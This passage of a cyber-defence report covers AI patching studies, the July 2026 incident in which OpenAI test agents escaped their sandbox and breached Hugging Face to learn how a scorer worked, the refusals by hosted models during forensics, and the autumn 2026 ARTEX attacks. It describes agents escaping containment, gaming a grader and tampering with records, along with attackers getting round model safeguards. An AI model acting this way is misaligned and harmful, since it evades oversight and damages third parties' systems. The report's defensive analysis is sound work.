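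Heldt and colleagues compared attack and repair using two OpenAI models in the same scaffold on 209 known memory flaws. GPT-5.5 triggered 201 of the flaws and repaired 178, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex triggered 161 and repaired 175. This suggests that an older model falls behind less at repair than at attack. However, the study counted a repair as successful if it stopped the crash, and by that measure GPT-5 also looks almost as good as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the true gap in repair is probably wider than three flaws.

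The same researchers tested seven systems, including open-weight models, on five programs whose flaws had no public fixes. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the highest repair score, 0.32 out of 1, compared with 0.22 for Claude Opus 5. The ranking could easily change with other programs, since the researchers tested only five and picked them themselves. Still, the result gives the agency no reason to think that a model it can host must be worse at repair than a closed one.

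The contest systems make poor use of newer models. Shen and colleagues reran Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it fixed 42.7 percent of the flaws. GPT-5, a model eleven months older, fixed 42.3 percent in OpenHands, an ordinary open-source coding scaffold, so Buttercup's older scaffold cancelled out the newer model's advantage. Atlantis did somewhat better, at 48.4 percent, with a larger budget. Parts of it date from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and follow fixed steps that made up for that model's weak planning but mostly hinder a stronger one.

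Researchers disagree about whether the model or the scaffold matters more. Xu and colleagues stress the scaffold, because Claude Code fixed 16 of 19 Java flaws from the contest while the best specialised design fixed 13. Team Atlanta found that the model mattered more, but it compared only general coding tools, which work similarly, whereas Xu and colleagues also tested rigid pipelines. Given either result, it makes sense for the agency to start with a general coding tool and use the best model it can get.

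A defender can also ask several models for a patch. When Team Atlanta had one model choose among patches from different agents, the chosen patch was usually at least as good as the best single agent's. Three candidates were enough, and adding more did not reliably help. Seeing the patches side by side probably makes a clumsy fix easier to spot.

### The released systems in 2026

All seven teams had to publish their systems, but the systems depended on the contest's cloud set-up and were hard to run anywhere else. *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes a common platform that removes this dependence. Its developers ran the winning system on the platform and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects.

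DARPA also offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000. The systems work outside the contest, although by then the teams had changed them to find real flaws and write readable reports.

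Operators of critical infrastructure were much harder to reach. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some didn't understand how such a system would work on their networks, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others wanted it but couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, through a partnership with the US health department. It had to build an entirely new system for this work, because device software usually comes compiled, without the source code that models read best.

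### From the patch to the user

A patch protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it, and publishing the patch can help attackers exploit the flaw before then. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. FreeBSD's fix for its file-server flaw, for example, checks that login data fits into the space available. An attacker who sees that check knows to send an unpatched server more data than fits. With commercial software, attackers can compare the compiled versions, which takes more work.

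Turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average, according to a 2017 study cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. In 2026, Mythos Preview did it in under a day in one case, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into exploits for around $1,000 each. Both 2026 results come from researchers' tests, so they show what attackers can now do but not how long a typical attack takes.

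Faster exploits do the most harm to organisations that used to patch quickly enough. If an exploit takes three weeks to develop, an organisation that installs every patch within two weeks finishes a week before the exploit is ready. If the exploit takes one day, the same organisation is exposed for 13 days. A hospital that takes 471 days to patch, the average that Guo and colleagues cite, is exposed for about 15 months in either case.

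Many organisations never installed updates that quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2025 British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Businesses with an update policy may not follow it, and some without one have software that updates itself.

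Murphy and Stone explain the low spending as a gamble that has often worked. Skilled attackers are scarce, and a small firm is safe if breaking in costs more than the attacker can expect to gain. If an attacker could expect $3,000 from robbing a small clinic, an attack that takes $10,000 of skilled labour would lose money. An AI model that can carry out the attack for $1,000 makes the clinic a target, even though nothing about the clinic has changed. Small firms tend to spend more only after an attack. The argument is convincing for crimes that a machine can complete alone, but less so for those in which people still have to negotiate a ransom or find a buyer for the data.

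### What a better model cannot speed up

Writing the patch is a small part of the delay before a fix is installed. Shen and colleagues cite a Google Project Zero figure that in 2021 software makers took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw. If a hospital then needs another 471 days to install the fix, using AI to cut the makers' time to zero would shorten the total from 523 days to 471, or by about a tenth. The days saved would also fall before the patch is public, when fewer attackers know about the flaw.

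None of these figures divides the hospital's share of the delay into staff, testing and old equipment, but a model could help with all three, and most with testing. The contest systems had to check their own patches, and DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, told Cybersecurity Dive that much of the discussion with infrastructure operators is about this ability. A model can write tests, run an update on a copy of a system and list what changed. This works for an appointment program on ordinary servers, but it is much harder for a custom-built substation controller if the operator has no spare to test on.

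Staff shortages are harder to solve. Someone has to decide when a ward can do without a machine, take it offline and take responsibility if it fails to restart. A model can prepare that work, but a person has to authorize it. Wrong patches add to the staff's workload, since an operator who knows that a fifth of AI-written patches may have hidden faults has good reason to test them before installing.

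Old equipment is the firmest limit on patching because some devices cannot take patches at all. The agency has to replace those devices or protect them by other means. For them, the best frontier model is no more useful than a trailing one.

AI could even lengthen the delay by producing more patches. A browser that updates itself can absorb hundreds of fixes a month, as Firefox did in April 2026. But if a hospital's engineers can test ten device updates a month and manufacturers release fifteen, the backlog grows by five every month.

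The agency has the most control over programs it wrote itself. It can install a fix before anyone outside sees the changed code, so attackers can't use the patch to find the flaw while it is still exploitable. But staff would first have to write tests for flaws that don't cause a crash, as they would when searching for flaws in these programs.

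## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: detecting frontier agents with other models

Patching can't keep every intruder out, so a defender also has to notice those who get in, remove them and find out what they took. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to do this against agents running on OpenAI's strongest models, with help from other AI models. Both companies published detailed accounts, and outside researchers studied OpenAI's records.

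### From a test at OpenAI to Hugging Face's servers

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of similar size that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI ran both without the safety filters its customers face, to find out the most they could do. The research model carried out most of the attack.

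Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But the agents could all download software packages from one internal server, and they discovered they could leave messages for each other there. Many had impossible tasks. Of the tasks mentioned in the messages, 93 percent were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. The agents looked for a way to cheat, found a zero-day vulnerability in the package server and used it to reach the internet.

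In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this message board, roughly 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. They are from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, and worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

Hugging Face later reconstructed 17,613 actions. The daily totals come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

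| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a way to send commands |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's servers and spreading |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

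On the Saturday, the agents uploaded datasets that exploited two flaws in the service that processes users' data. One flaw exposed passwords and source code, and the other let the agents run their own commands. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands in one part of that service to administrator-level control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

The individual weaknesses were ordinary. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* lists excessive permissions, reusable credentials, exposed secrets and unsafe handling of outside data, and adds that a skilled person might have found the same route. But a person could not have kept up with the agents, which averaged more than five actions a minute on the Saturday. Most of what they tried over the whole campaign failed.

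### How weak signals revealed the intruder

A large company's security tools produce more warnings than its staff can read. A warning might appear when a server contacts an unfamiliar website or a program opens a file it has never used before, and the cause is nearly always innocent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company uses a language model for triage, which means sorting these warnings to separate real threats from routine activity.

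Several of Hugging Face's tools detected unusual activity during the attack. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) mentions tools that monitored running programs and collected logs centrally. An AI agent then identified these signals as parts of one attack.

An example with invented numbers shows why connecting signals is useful. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and watches each for three kinds of odd behaviour. On any day, each kind appears on 5 percent of healthy servers and on 80 percent of servers with an intruder, independently of the other two.

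| Signals needed to raise an alarm | False alarms per day | Chance of noticing an intruder on one server |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 143 | 99% |
| At least two | 7 | 90% |
| All three | 0.1 | 51% |

With the first rule, staff would have to look into 143 false alarms a day. Requiring two signals cuts that to about seven and still catches nine intruders in ten.

Real signals aren't independent, because a routine software update can set off all three on hundreds of servers at once. A simple counting rule can't tell the update from an attack. A language model that reads the update schedule alongside the alarms might be able to, and it wouldn't need to plan a long operation. Hacking tests suggest that a model from late 2025 can do such short tasks, but they are only indirect evidence about reading alarms. Hugging Face does not name the model that sorted its alarms, so we can't tell from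 the incident how old a model could have done the job.

Some of the detection may not need a language model. The security software company Elastic says its existing detection rules target the kinds of behaviour seen in this attack. Elastic has a product to sell, and it is much easier to match rules to an attack after the details are published. But the claim is plausible because, once inside, the agents followed the usual sequence of looking around, collecting credentials and moving to more powerful systems.

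### Two and a half days inside

The AI system recognised the attack but did not mark the alert as critical, so it did not page the on-call staff immediately. Hugging Face said it lost valuable response time as a result. Hugging Face also said in its disclosure that connecting the signals had flagged the compromise. The problem was therefore the alert's priority and not, as noze reads the events, a failure to connect the signals during the attack.

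The agents were inside Hugging Face's network for about two and a half days, including a weekend. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on the Monday, after the security team had cut off their access. The agents had needed less than a quarter of their time inside the network to get from the dataset service to administrator-level control. If the first alert came early on the Saturday, a team that responded within an hour or two might have confined them to the dataset service.

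Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. A defender with a trailing model can do the same if it has staff on call. A small hospital with no security staff at weekends would have to pay an outside firm to respond or let software disconnect machines automatically.

OpenAI took longer to notice, even though it had far stronger models than most defenders. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning on OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package server. They took the server offline and made repairs, and the company resumed its cyber tests two days later.

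The next useful alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response to the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

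OpenAI's Codex product uses a model to review an agent's riskier actions before they run. OpenAI had not used this reviewer in the test environment, but when it later tried the reviewer on records of the incident, it found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. If the agency's older model is already reading the right logs and someone acts on its warnings, it could do more good than a frontier model.

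### What the agents reached

Hugging Face and OpenAI largely agree on the damage. The agents ran commands on 41 of the production servers that handle datasets, took credentials for several internal services, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read an internal operational database. Hugging Face found no sign that they had changed it, and found no large outbound transfer of data in its network records.

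They opened customer content in only five datasets, which appear to contain cybersecurity test problems and solutions. They did not alter any public models or published software. They gained permission to change some internal code and submitted one change, apparently to make Hugging Face's automatic build system run it and reveal more credentials. Restrictions on what the build system could run blocked this, and nothing from the change reached customers.

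The harm was small partly because the agents wanted something of little value to anyone else. Hugging Face believed they were trying to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already had a way to produce the correct answers but thought an automated scorer would reject those answers as cheating. They mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked. A spy or saboteur with the same access could have done much more harm in two and a half days.

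Some ordinary security decisions made a large difference. One internal service used the same powerful credential for several groups of servers, so stealing it gave the agents control of all of them almost at once. The company's main production database accepted connections only from approved network addresses, and both of the agents' attempts to enter it failed. Hugging Face needed no AI model to set up this restriction.

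The security team contained the attack by finding the vulnerable dataset service, shutting it down and cutting the agents off from the internal network. It then replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), helped investigate the intrusion after people had contained it (EconoTimes, *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks*, 2026). Some headlines wrongly credited the model with containing the attack, including Shen's *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

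### Rebuilding the attack with GLM-5.2

An intruder can return with any stolen credential that still works, so Hugging Face had to find out which credentials the agents had seen. The evidence was scattered over thousands of actions, and much of it was unreadable.

The agents had split stolen data and commands into pieces, compressed them and scrambled them with a key. GLM-5.2 helped investigators work out the scheme and recover the key, which had leaked into the logs. The investigators could then read the hidden material, and they found about four times as many exposed secrets as an ordinary search of the logs had. The model also helped build a tool for browsing the agents' actions.

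Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) presents the resulting timeline of the attack. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces a summary that puts the actions into about 6,280 groups. At two minutes per group, a person would need 209 hours, or more than five working weeks, to read and understand them all. Hugging Face says its analysis agents did in hours what would usually take days.

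This kind of work suits a weaker model because most of it divides into short pieces that don't require a long plan. Decoding is also easy to check, since a wrong key produces gibberish and the right one produces readable text. The model can make many wrong attempts and discard them, as a patching system can discard patches that fail its tests. Other parts of the investigation have no such check. Hugging Face also used the model to separate real damage from decoys, where a mistake could lead a company to overlook a system that the intruder still controls.

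A defender can protect itself against some of these mistakes by also cancelling credentials that it doesn't know were stolen. If an attack exposes 100 credentials and the investigators find 25, cancelling only those leaves 75 that the attacker can still use. Hugging Face replaced credentials even for server groups that the agents had not directly entered. A hospital could do the same, but it might have to set up hundreds of devices again, so a more complete list of stolen credentials would save it a lot of work.

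Hugging Face was also unusually lucky to obtain some of the agents' own logs while stopping the intrusion. The logs came from an outside server that the agents had taken over and used as a base. They recorded commands the agents had sent, which the company could match to its own records. Most victims have only their own logs, and an intruder may have deleted some of those. Without the agents' logs, GLM-5.2 might have reconstructed much less.

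OpenAI's records provide a partial check on Hugging Face's reconstruction. The check isn't independent, because OpenAI had admitted its role six days before the timeline appeared and the companies were already working together. Both companies describe the same flaws and the same spread through the servers, and both say the attack failed to alter any published software. Hugging Face's account is weaker on who was attacking and why. It describes the attacker as a single agent that kept rebuilding its tools, whereas Wijk and colleagues found hundreds of agents sharing tools and dividing up work. That error hardly matters for deciding which servers to rebuild.

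### Why the hosted models refused

Before using GLM-5.2, Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with frontier models that it accessed through their developers' services. ZenML identifies these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The company had to send them large amounts of real attack code and stolen data, and the providers' safety filters blocked these requests.

A filter struggles to distinguish an attacker from an investigator because both may send the same code and ask the same question. Someone who asks what a piece of malicious code does may be cleaning an infected server or trying to improve the code. The difference is whether the person has permission to work on the system, and the text of a request doesn't show that. Providers also can't rely on what users say about themselves, since the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude's help by claiming to work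 for legitimate security firms.

The attacker had no such restriction, because OpenAI had turned its filters off. Hugging Face did not know that when it published its first account. It pointed out that the attacker might have bypassed a hosted model's filters or used an unrestricted open-weight model, and that either way the filters would have stopped only the defender.

Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. This protects them from refusals and keeps sensitive data in-house. The logs contained working credentials, and sending them to an outside provider would have given them another place to leak from. A hospital's logs might also contain patient records. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models and was sharing its experience with the providers.

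*GPT内测失控，入侵Hugging Face！GLM-5.2追查万条记录救场* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, included support for Hugging Face's defences among its measures after the incident. That helps Hugging Face, but it doesn't assure a hospital that a filter will let its requests through during a future attack.

Providers could solve much of the problem by giving vetted defenders a version of the model with fewer filters. Defenders would need approval before an attack, because a company can't wait several days for paperwork while an intruder is in its network. Vetting doesn't help an organisation that isn't allowed to send its logs abroad.

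An open-weight model on an agency's own servers may still refuse some requests because developers train it to, although users can alter the model or often get around the restrictions. The agency should test its model on the logs and malicious code from an old incident, and measure how much it decodes correctly and how often it refuses. noze recommends that an incident plan name the model to use when the usual one refuses. The agency would also need enough free hardware to run that model during the incident. Hugging Face used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which needs less memory because it stores the model's parameters less precisely.

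### Months behind a noisy attacker

The investigation is evidence that a weaker model can help analyze a stronger model's attack. But GLM-5.2 had come out only the month before and was four to seven months behind the public frontier on hacking tests. The main attacking model may have been further ahead of it than that, since OpenAI had never released that model.

An agency whose model is one or two years behind can't assume it would do as well. But much of the forensic work consisted of short tasks, where a lag probably matters least. The agency could test this by giving an older model the same kind of encoded logs and counting how many secrets it recovers.

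The attack was also unusually noisy, which probably made it easier to detect. The agents took about 12,700 of their recorded actions from the Saturday onwards, although Hugging Face could not see all of them. If each action had a one in 1,000 chance of setting off a warning, 12,000 actions would set off about 12. A patient spy could take far fewer actions, and one who took only 200 would have an 82 percent chance of setting off no warnings.

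A high volume of attacker actions can also hurt the defender, because the few that succeed are hidden among thousands of failures. Hugging Face concludes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (quoted in Willison, 2026) that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". So a noisy attack is easier to notice but harder to reconstruct, and an AI model helps most with the reconstruction.

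It is less clear how hard the agents tried to hide. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents they studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own work. In every case the researchers saw, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

Those findings concern OpenAI's records, though, not what Hugging Face's security team could see. Against Hugging Face, the agents scrambled their data, sent commands through ordinary public websites and removed some traces of their activity. These methods would have defeated a simple search of the logs, whatever the agents' reasons for using them. Still, nobody had told the agents to stay unnoticed, and they apparently gave little weight to getting caught. An intelligence service would probably choose its actions more carefully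 and stop when it saw signs of an investigation.

### Tests of detection and live defence

Controlled tests have been less encouraging than the Hugging Face case. The security company Simbian asked 11 models to find traces of attacks in raw logs, and none passed its benchmark. Hugging Face's triage system had an easier task, because other tools had already picked out suspicious events for it. Simbian sells AI products for security teams and benefits if customers conclude that a model alone isn't enough. Even so, the result is a good reason for the agency to keep its conventional detection tools and have its model sort their warnings.

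*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents at simultaneous attack and defence in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking contests. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to break into the other team's machine while defending their own. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent. The defending agent started with full control of its team's machine, while the attacking agent started with only its target's network address.

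The 23 matches gave 46 results for each role.

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacking agent got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It also kept its services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| It also kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

By the loosest standard, defence succeeded about twice as often as attack, a statistically significant difference. The difference was not significant when the defender also had to keep its services running, or when it had to do that and prevent every intrusion.

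Teams failed the strictest standard 85 percent of the time, although attackers got in on only 28 percent of attempts. A team that kept attackers out still failed if it had patched nothing or if its services had gone down. More than half of the matches ended in a draw, often because neither side achieved much.

The sample is also too small to show that attack and defence are evenly matched. Attackers got in almost twice as often as defenders met the strictest standard, and with only 46 results for each role, a real advantage of that size could easily go undetected. The researchers did not control for the difficulty of the machines. Two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software used in the test, and they all end the paper by urging defenders to adopt such tools.

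All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The contest therefore compares attack and defence when both sides use the same model, one about as old as the agency's. It does not measure how much a defender loses by using an older model than the attacker. A simple extension would be to rerun the contest on the same machines, with Sonnet 4 defending against a 2026 model. The contest also gave the defender no head start, whereas the agency can search and patch its systems for months before an attack.

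The most useful result for a hospital may be that only 11 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw kept their services fully available. Sometimes the agent had damaged something unrelated, such as remote login. Hugging Face stopped its intruder by shutting down the dataset service, which inconvenienced users but endangered nobody. Shutting down a hospital's patient records or ward equipment could endanger patients. Before a hospital lets any model act on its own, it has to decide which machines the model may disconnect and which ones need a person's approval, even at night.

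## The attacks of autumn 2026: how much basic hardening prevents

Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but from about September 2026 growing numbers of people deliberately used AI agents to break into organisations. Many of these attackers used cheap or older models, so their attacks are good evidence about the intruders an agency is most likely to face.

### The rise in attacks

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used what the centre calls agentic offensive frameworks, software originally written for authorised security tests that lets a language model scan a network, pick a way in and carry out the attack. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026),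 such an attack tries each of the victim's internet-facing systems in quick succession. The damage ranged from outages to intruders taking over systems.

The wave of attacks appeared in Asia in September and then spread, according to LeMagIT's *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend* (2026). Its size is hard to judge from victims' reports, because several reported breaches can come from one attack on a shared supplier.

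The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title doesn't imply that the attackers had unusually strong models.

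The size of the British rise is unclear too. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, even though software makers were fixing record numbers of them. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September. Both accounts can be true if AI-assisted attacks grew from a small base, or if victims took weeks to report them.

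### The models behind the attacks

The framework attackers used most was ARTEX, which a developer published on GitHub in the summer and withdrew in October after reports of abuse, though copies still circulate. ARTEX doesn't include a model, so users connect either a hosted frontier model such as Claude or GPT or an open-weight one such as GLM or Kimi. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), which draws on analysis of ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, reports that Chinese models were the most common, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI explains that these models are fairly capable, cost little and show no visible safeguards when the user describes the attack as a security test.

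Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, says the DeepSeek models are older and their safeguards are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and ask again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, without suggesting how to look for one. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider insert their own commands into a database query.

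Attacks that used weak models could still be fast and harmful. Some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions.

An agency can download the same DeepSeek models, so it need not be behind these attackers. If it has installed GLM-5.3, it may well be ahead of them. But the evidence about attackers' models probably over-represents careless users. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet by early November, and a skilled group would be less likely to leave one exposed. The NCSC also names illegal resellers of access to hosted models. Their customers may have a frontier model, although they still have to get past any filters the provider applies.

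The agency can also use the attackers' method on itself. The FBI recommends automated testing to find routes to higher privileges before an intruder does, and these frameworks were built for this kind of testing. An agency that runs one with a cheap open model would find many of the openings a typical attacker would. It should first check the framework's code, since a copy from a stranger may contain something harmful, and try it on a duplicate of the hospital's network, since an agent that tests a live system can break it.

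### Would good practice have stopped them?

The NCSC's officials wrote that nearly everything the centre had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice". Their full sentence goes beyond the basics to include modern approaches such as zero trust, in which systems check every request even when it comes from inside the network, and the diligent use of technical controls suited to each organisation.

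The FBI's list of ARTEX techniques largely supports the claim.

| What the attackers used | What could have blocked it |
|---|---|
| Administrator passwords written into a web page's code | Removing the password and requiring a second login check |
| Web services that asked for no login | Requiring a login, or taking the service offline |
| SQL injection and similar flaws in web applications | Fixing the code, or placing the application behind a login |
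| Leaked credentials and stolen settings for remote access | A login check tied to the employee's own device |
| A supplier's credentials that also opened its customers' systems | Limiting what the supplier can reach |
| Old signing keys, used to forge an administrator's login | Replacing keys regularly |

CISA likewise finds that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques attackers use or the flaws they target. The NCSC thinks the frameworks' tools give a typical attacker nothing they could not already get (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

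However, the claim covers only attacks the NCSC has seen. Framework attacks are easy to notice, but the count leaves out any quieter intrusions that nobody detected. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be designed to be stealthier.

"Can be prevented" also assumes that an organisation applies good practice everywhere, which is much harder than applying it in most places. Suppose an organisation has 200 systems on the internet, each with an independent 1 percent chance of containing an easy mistake. The chance that at least one contains a mistake is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 percent. An agent can try all 200, while a human intruder with time to try only 20 would have an 18 percent chance of finding a mistake. If the organisation cuts the number of systems on the internet to 20, the agent's chance also falls to 18 percent.

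AI lets attackers be thorough with little effort, so defenders can no longer count on a few forgotten systems going unnoticed. Old, neglected equipment is a large part of the problem. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears away the brush. The damage would fall on organizations that still use old equipment, including some hospitals.

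### What each measure stops, and what it costs

Hardening mostly blocks things an attacker needs besides a flaw, such as a connection to the machine, a valid login or a path to the data. It therefore helps whether a person, a cheap model or a frontier model found the flaw.

Taking a system off the internet is the simplest example, because outsiders can then no longer attack it directly. The FBI warns that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, including supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps, so the first step is a complete inventory. The work mostly takes staff time, and it causes some inconvenience for employees, who must connect through a protected gateway. The gateway itself becomes a target, and some systems, such as a hospital's patient portal, have to stay online.

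Systems that stay online need fast patching, and the NCSC now asks for patches within hours rather than days. Patching this fast has its own risks. Johnson mentions American outages that appear to be partly the result of widespread patching of flaws found with AI. A week earlier, Stanton (2026) had reported in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of November's outages to ARTEX or to cyberattacks, and that the causes of some remained unclear. A hospital that patches within hours needs a quick way to undo a bad patch.

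Strong login checks make a stolen password useless by itself. With a passkey, the user's device proves that it holds a secret key without sending the key, and it does so only for the genuine website, so a fake login page collects nothing an attacker can reuse. Passkeys also defeat password spraying, where attackers try a few common passwords on many accounts, as they did in the campaigns the FBI describes. But programs also log in to each other, and they can't confirm a login on a phone. The FBI finds that attackers increasingly take over these machine accounts, because activity from these accounts blends in with normal business. A flaw in the login system can also let an intruder in without any valid login. For a hospital, the main expense is likely to be replacing or isolating old software that accepts only passwords.

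Least access gives each person and program only the permissions their work requires, which limits what an intruder can do with a stolen account. At Hugging Face, one overly powerful credential had opened several groups of servers. The FBI also wants organisations to replace permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones. Narrow permissions probably help more than short lifetimes against an AI agent, because it can use a stolen credential within seconds. Permissions need constant updating as jobs and programs change. Permissions that are too tight can also keep a doctor from a patient's record in an emergency, so a hospital needs an override that logs who used it. Least access doesn't help when an account needs wide permissions, or when a flaw turns an ordinary user into an administrator.

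Network separation limits where an intruder can go next. In an undivided hospital network of 1,000 machines, someone who controls one machine can try to reach the other 999. If the hospital divides the network into 20 isolated groups of 50, they can try to reach only 49. In practice, some connections between groups have to stay open, often for suppliers, and an intruder can follow those. According to JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a compromise affecting customers of the ConnectWise Cloud Backup service led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 connected customer systems. Separation is difficult because the hospital has to find out which devices need to communicate, and a wrong guess can cut a ward's monitors off from the nurses' station.

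Memory-safe languages remove a whole class of flaws. Languages such as Rust stop a program from writing past the end of a memory area or using memory it has released, except in sections that the programmer explicitly exempts. The FreeBSD flaw that AISLE's small models recognised could not have worked the same way in ordinary Rust code. But none of the entry methods that the FBI lists for ARTEX clearly relies on a memory error. Rewriting software in a safe language would have done little against this autumn's attackers, since the new program could still contain an SQL injection flaw or fail to require a password. It would help more against a frontier model, which can find and exploit memory errors in browsers and operating systems. Rewriting old software is slow and expensive, and the agency can't do it for products it buys, so it makes most sense to use these languages for new programs and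 for the few old ones that handle data from strangers.

Offline backups help even after every other defence has failed. An intruder who controls a hospital's network can encrypt or delete every copy they can reach, but not a disk in a locked cupboard. A cloud backup gives less protection if the intruder can log in to it, as the attack on the backup service's customers suggests. The hospital still loses whatever changed since the last copy, and it has to practise restoring its systems, which takes staff away from other work. It also has to check that the copy doesn't contain an account the intruder created before the backup. Backups can't undo a theft, so they would not have helped the 67,000 people in South Korea.

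These measures also slow an intruder down, which gives the defender time to respond. The FBI found that security software on individual machines had blocked some ARTEX attempts to move through a network. The agents also made lists of machines that lacked this software, so gaps in coverage are dangerous. Because these attacks move quickly, the FBI advises organisations to automatically cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, and to have people review those decisions afterwards.

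British advice is more cautious about giving AI that job. The NCSC's David Chismon considers autonomous AI defence too immature to rely on, which is one reason he expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The two positions are compatible if the automatic response is a simple rule that staff have already tested. CISA similarly recommends naming people who may carry out containment steps the organisation has already approved and tested.

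Outside help may be hard to hire when many organisations need it at once. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, describes firms that can't keep up with the rise in attacks, though not every firm agrees there is a shortage.

### Deceived staff and hijacked AI tools

Attacks that rely on deceiving people can get past many of these measures. For example, a group that spends months preparing to rob one company could pose as an employer, invite the company's staff to sham job interviews, and use what it learns to take over an AI tool the company runs.

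The group could do all this without AI of its own, but AI could reduce the staff such attacks need and so make them more common. If a model can prepare convincing interviews, a group with only enough staff to deceive one company could target several at once.

The case is hard to defend against because patient attackers can get people to do things that no scanner would flag. Login checks help little if a deceived employee with a valid login does what the attacker wants. Limiting users to the access they need helps more, as long as the limits cover the organisation's AI tools as well as its staff. An agent that reads email and can also change records may have more access than any one employee should.

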